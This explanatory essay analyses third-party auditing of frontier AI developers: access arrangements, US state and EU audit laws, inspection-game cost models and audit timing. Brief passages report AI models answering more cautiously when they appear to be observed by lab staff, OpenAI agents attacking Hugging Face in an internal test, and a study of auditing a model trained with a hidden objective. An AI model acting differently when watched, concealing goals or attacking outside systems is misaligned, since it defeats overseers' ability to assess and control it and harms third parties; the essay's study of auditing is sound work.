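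These terms came after a dispute. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who sees only a favourable review from this tier can't rule out that Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

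METR is also better placed than most auditors to report bad news. It takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This removes the fee that corrupted audits in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR and can decide whether to renew the arrangement. Some critics compare this to the conflicts of interest in accounting and would prefer state regulation.

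Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six researchers would struggle even to keep up with a frontier developer's internal documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots don't meet that standard.

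More evaluators would also make back-checks possible. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly working on different questions, so they will seldom be able to contradict each other. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once in the long term. If an outside body occasionally picked one of METR's conclusions at random and had another evaluator test it with the same access, both METR and Anthropic would have to consider the chance that a misleading report would be exposed.

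## How well the models fit frontier AI developers

METR, Apollo and the other outside assessors work inside frontier developers because the developers agreed to it. As of late November 2026, no American law requires a developer to let outsiders check its safety claims. Illinois will be the first state to do so.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Outside audit | Timing | Status in late November 2026 |
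|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Required for large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Not required | | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary, but auditors must meet state rules | Up to the developer | Signed in September 2026 |
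| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate a model | When it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk | In force |
| White House Accord | Promised by the companies that signed | | Voluntary |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to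 report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor has to check incident reporting only to the extent that the developer's framework covers it.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the audit relatively modest because it tests whether a developer followed its own framework, not what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The ban on false statements seems to make the audit somewhat broader, since an auditor can hardly judge whether a statement about risk was misleading without looking at the evidence behind it. But the auditor only has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", and an auditor short of time could interpret that narrowly.

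The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can ban note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The audit clause doesn't mention interviews with staff. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor can expect to be hired again. The duty to follow a framework begins in January 2028, so the first useful audit reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead.

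The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Cooley agrees. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit, but according to the NYU centre, New York dropped its audit clause during negotiations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that in November, New York launched a research centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. The new centre could become a public evaluator if developers give it enough access.

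California's two auditor laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks can also apply to become *independent verification organizations*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit under the law may help a developer that is later sued for harm, since courts must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. An executive order has brought some deadlines forward, and registration should open in 2027.

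The main change since October is a set of recommendations from a panel, which California published in November. The panel recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations are not binding without legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue quickly from January.

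The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access can be fined. The article sets no schedule for evaluations, so the Commission decides case by case, like the regulator in the basic model. A voluntary EU code of practice adds outside evaluations for the riskiest models, but it exempts developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

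Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The Associated Press reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee but has no legal force. In *United States*, Tam lists the accord among the voluntary measures the Trump administration has favoured and notes that several bills requiring independent audits have not yet become law. One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the leading developers.

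### Deterring lies and finding mistakes

Illinois will audit every large developer every year. In the running example, a committed regulator whose audits caught 80% of false claims needed to audit only a quarter of claims. The extra audits may still be useful, because the one-quarter rate was calculated only to stop developers from lying. A developer that sincerely believes a false claim will make it at any audit rate, so the regulator has to find the mistake.

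Such mistakes are likely because even a careful developer can't fully trust its own tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes research by Transluce which found that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effect was small on average, but it makes a model look safer to its developer than it will be for the public.

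Write e for the fraction of safety claims that are honest errors. An audit then averts harm worth edL on average, so auditing every claim pays when

edL > c.

At a detection rate of 0.8, an audit cost of 2 and an averted harm of 20, catching mistakes justifies the cost of an audit only if more than 12.5% of claims are mistaken. If the harm is 2,000, the threshold is 0.125%, or one claim in 800. Below the threshold, the regulator should do no more audits than deterrence requires. The regulator should audit every claim if the share of mistaken claims is above the threshold, because each further audit is worth as much as the last.

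| Detection rate | Audit probability needed to deter lying | Share of mistaken claims above which auditing all of them pays, if L = 20 | The same, if L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | none is enough | 100% | 1% |

The developer's gain and penalty affect only the audit probability needed for deterrence, while the harm and the cost of an audit affect only the error thresholds. An audit too weak to deter lying can therefore still be worth doing to catch mistakes. At a detection rate of 0.1, for example, no audit rate deters lying. But if the harm is 2,000 and 2% of claims are mistaken, each audit averts an expected harm of 4 and costs 2.

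In practice, auditors probably catch a much larger share of mistakes than of lies, because an honest developer helps them. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at their first assurance level can't detect intentional concealment. Audits at the second level can catch negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice, but they still rely on the assumption that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Suppose such an audit catches 60% of mistakes and 10% of carefully hidden lies. With a harm of 2,000, auditing every claim is worthwhile if more than 0.17% are mistaken, but a determined liar would usually go undetected. A clean report is therefore good evidence that the developer was careful, but weak evidence that it was truthful.

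The harm averted is the hardest to estimate because it combines the size of a disaster with its probability. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. Suppose a $1 million audit catches 60% of mistakes, and an unsafe release has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the amount at which Illinois treats a risk to property as catastrophic. The harm averted, L, is then $10 million, and auditing every release pays only if more than 17% of the claims are mistaken. If the damage would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.17%. Informed people disagree about such risks by more than a factor of 100, so the formula can't settle whether to audit every release.

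Waiting for an audit can also cost a developer more than the auditors do. If the delay costs another $20 million, the threshold in the $100 billion case rises from 0.17% to 3.5%. Starting the audit during training avoids most of this cost.

Audit fees are a weak reason to leave claims unchecked. If six developers each make four major releases a year, auditing all 24 at $1 million apiece would cost $24 million. Auditing a random quarter of them instead would save $18 million, which is less than 4% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois counts as large. With so few developers and such large potential harms, auditing every major claim may be the best policy. The regulator would then have to decide how thorough the audits should be and when to do them.

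Using the same audit to deter lies and find mistakes creates a conflict. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could guide regulators' investigations and become evidence in lawsuits. A developer that heeds this warning will volunteer less information, and auditors will miss mistakes they would otherwise have found. Aviation partly separates the two tasks. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting errors since 1976, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reports it to NASA within ten days. AI auditors could similarly report honest errors for correction and refer a case for punishment only when they find evidence that the developer knew its claim was false.

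### Testing the assumptions

Many of the examples so far involved 100 similar developers, but the frontier has only a handful. Having so few weakens promises to audit at random, though it doesn't affect the deterrence threshold, which depends only on one developer's own gains and losses. The random schedule calculated from Achim and Knoepfle's model had about seven audits a year for 100 developers. With six developers, there would be no audits in two years out of three, so nobody could tell whether the regulator was keeping its word. The regulator can solve this by auditing on fixed dates, which works even with a single developer, or by randomly choosing individual claims and records to audit, since even one developer produces large numbers of them.

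The imbalance of power is harder to fix. A regulator with 100 small firms can close one, but a government may be unwilling to close an AI developer whose models it uses for its own work or that it regards as a national asset. Developers will expect this, which lowers F whatever the statute provides.

The models also assume that a claim is either true or false. "We tested the model without safeguards and it failed 95% of the tasks" fits this assumption, but "the remaining risk is acceptable" is a judgement on which competent experts differ. A regulator that punished developers whenever an auditor disagreed with them would punish many honest ones. For example, if auditors reject 60% of unsafe products and 20% of safe ones, and the audit rate is just high enough to deter lying, a safe developer expects to earn 6.7 instead of 10.

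The assumption can be repaired by separating the facts in a safety claim from the judgements. Penalties should apply to the facts, such as which tests the developer ran and what they found. A second opinion is more useful for the judgements, and publishing a disagreement is better than punishing it. This works only if developers make definite commitments. The NYU centre points out that some existing frameworks state only that the company "may" ask for outside expert input, which the company can't violate by not asking.

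Next, the product has to stay the same long enough for an audit's findings to be useful. Achim and Knoepfle's model treats changes as random shocks that arrive at a known average rate. With the numbers used earlier, a product with one shock a year needs an audit about every 2.4 years, so an annual audit is ample, but a product with twelve shocks a year needs one about every four months. However, developers choose when to release new versions, so releases aren't random shocks. A developer could pass an audit in January and release a careless update in February. An audit schedule can account for this only if a release can trigger an audit.

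The assumption about harm fails more seriously. In the running example, a regulator can accept some unsafe products as long as the total loss is low, and a large enough penalty works as well after the harm as before it. Neither holds for a disaster that kills thousands of people. The developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage, and a fine wouldn't undo it. A regulator also can't find the right audit rate by trial and error if one error could be catastrophic. The best fix is to audit before the harm can happen, when the regulator can still stop the product and deny the developer its gain.

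Finally, nobody knows the gain or the penalty very well. California's suit against OpenAI shows how much a penalty can depend on how a court counts violations. An early release might bring a few weeks of extra sales or a lasting lead over competitors. Suppose the regulator knows only that the gain is between a tenth of the penalty and twice the penalty. If a caught developer forfeits its gain, the required value of pd is between 0.09 and 0.67. A regulator that wants to be sure of deterring lies must plan for 0.67, so even if it audits every claim, it must catch two thirds of the false ones. This uncertainty is another reason to audit every major claim and to put more work into each audit.

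### Calendar, triggered and continuous audits

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of an audit to how quickly its subject changes. They would examine a company's governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, add reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

Calendar audits suit the parts of a developer that change slowly, such as its safety culture. A company can't build one in the week before an audit, so knowing the date helps it little. Fixed dates are also easier for a regulator to keep to and for auditors to plan around. They work less well for individual models. If a developer replaces its model every three months and the auditor comes at the end of the year, three of the four models have already been replaced. The audit may still expose false claims about them, but too late to prevent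 most of the harm, and the developer has already earned its money from them.

Known audit dates also give developers time to rehearse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one. This would help an honest company correct its mistakes, but a dishonest one could use it to learn what auditors overlook.

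An audit triggered by a release can check a claim while the regulator can still act on it. This matters most when penalties are small, because a developer that keeps its gain from lying may be better off even if an audit after release exposes it.

However, waiting until release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and developers may use a powerful model inside the company long before they sell it. Brundage and colleagues therefore include training runs among the events that can trigger a review. California's proposal for independent testing throughout training would also cover this period.

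A capability threshold is a more selective trigger, because auditors would come only when a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. But developers usually test for the capability themselves, and they can stay below the threshold by testing half-heartedly. The computing power used in training, which Illinois uses to define a frontier model, is harder to understate but is a cruder guide to danger.

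Every trigger also creates a new claim that a developer could falsify, which is that nothing has happened to trigger an audit. A developer might describe a major update as minor or split it into several small ones. The models' random audits suit these claims well because developers make many of them and each is fairly quick to check. Suppose six developers together make 24 major releases and 300 minor updates a year. The regulator could audit all 24 releases and check a random 75 of the updates, which is just enough to deter developers from misdescribing updates if the detection rate is 0.8.

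Continuous monitoring leaves developers no unwatched period in which to cheat. It can show, for instance, that a developer has switched off a safeguard or that the model on sale is no longer the one auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues combine it with *live certification*, in which a material change to the model or its safety settings downgrades the certificate until an auditor reviews the change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

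Monitoring is expensive and only as reliable as its data. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that controls the monitoring system may also be able to tamper with it. Experts also disagree about what monitoring can find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, since a sample of ordinary use can correct for models that behave well only in tests, but it can't show what a model would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

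The three kinds of audit work best together, but Illinois requires only the first. The most valuable addition would be an audit at or before each major release, because it protects against honest errors and removes the gain from lying. Auditors could then focus an annual audit on the company as a whole.

### The supply of auditors

There may not be enough qualified people to audit every major claim. Technology industry groups made this objection to the Illinois law, arguing that certified auditors, established methods and agreed safety standards didn't exist. The NYU centre replied that the requirement doesn't begin until 2028 and would encourage people to enter the field. That is plausible for checks on whether a company followed its procedures, which resemble other compliance work, but less plausible for deep technical audits, which require the skilled people developers most want to hire.

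Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also says auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If he is right, AI tools that read documents faster will only partly solve the shortage.

A rough calculation shows how the shortage affects the choice between frequency and depth. Apollo's project at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If each of the 24 major releases needed an audit of that size, the industry would need 48 full-time auditors. If only 20 were available, they could audit ten releases in depth, and if those audits caught 80% of mistakes, they would find a third of the industry's total. Auditing all 24 releases would leave less than half as much work for each audit, so it would find more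 mistakes only if these shorter audits caught more than a third of the mistakes in each release.

The best audit schedule depends on how quickly auditors find problems. If they find the worst ones in the first few weeks, they should look briefly at every release. If they need weeks just to understand a company's systems, they should do fewer audits or stay with the same developer for longer. But long stays can weaken auditors' independence. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, called embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

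A small profession is also hard to discipline. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms. When American prosecutors had a case against one of them, KPMG, in 2005, they settled instead of charging it, and many observers thought they were afraid of leaving only three. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, a threat to revoke one's licence might be no more believable than a threat to charge KPMG. Rules against auditors reviewing their own work and hiring recent employees of the audited company would further reduce the number of eligible auditors.

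Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. California's panel has suggested funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. This would make auditing more expensive when the state wants more of it, so the money would be better spent on training auditors.

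### Whether the models mislead

A critic could fairly object that the models treat safety as a matter of honesty, when the greater danger may be that developers don't understand their own products, and that they are designed to save money on audits that cost little compared with the harm at stake. Their numbers can also seem more precise than they are, since nobody has measured G, F or L for a frontier developer. A regulator that took the running example literally might leave three quarters of all safety claims unchecked, although any of them could concern a model capable of killing many people.

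The models also assume that exposing a problem solves it by keeping the product off the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In Illinois, for example, auditors can recommend improvements, but the audit clause gives them no power to stop a release.

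Defenders of the models can answer that the most useful results don't depend on exact numbers. If a developer keeps a gain larger than the penalty, no number of audits will deter it. Neither will an auditor that never finds hidden evidence or one that the developer has bribed. These results explain a good deal about Boeing and Gujarat, and they reveal weaknesses in the new laws that people would miss if they only called for more oversight. Illinois has set how often audits must happen, which is the easiest part of the problem, but developers still choose their auditors, and the penalties are small compared with what an early release could earn. The argument for auditing every major claim comes from the same kind of cost comparison, once it includes honest errors.

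The models are also useful within an audit, where the original inspection game applies to test results instead of companies, because auditors can't check every result even if they visit every company. Suppose a system card reports 200 test results and the auditor repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random. If repeating a test always exposes a false result, a developer that falsified ten results has a 66% chance of being caught, and one that falsified a single result has a 10% chance. The auditor would have to repeat 40 tests to reach the deterrence threshold of 0.2 for a single false result. It would do better to check the results that matter most for the release more often, since a developer gains most from falsifying those.

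The critics have a stronger case about the numbers, but at least one of these, the detection rate, can be measured. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams that didn't know what it was to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a planted fault in a model isn't the same as a lie by a company. But regulators could run similar tests on auditors before licensing them, for instance by planting false results in a set of company records and counting how many each auditor finds.
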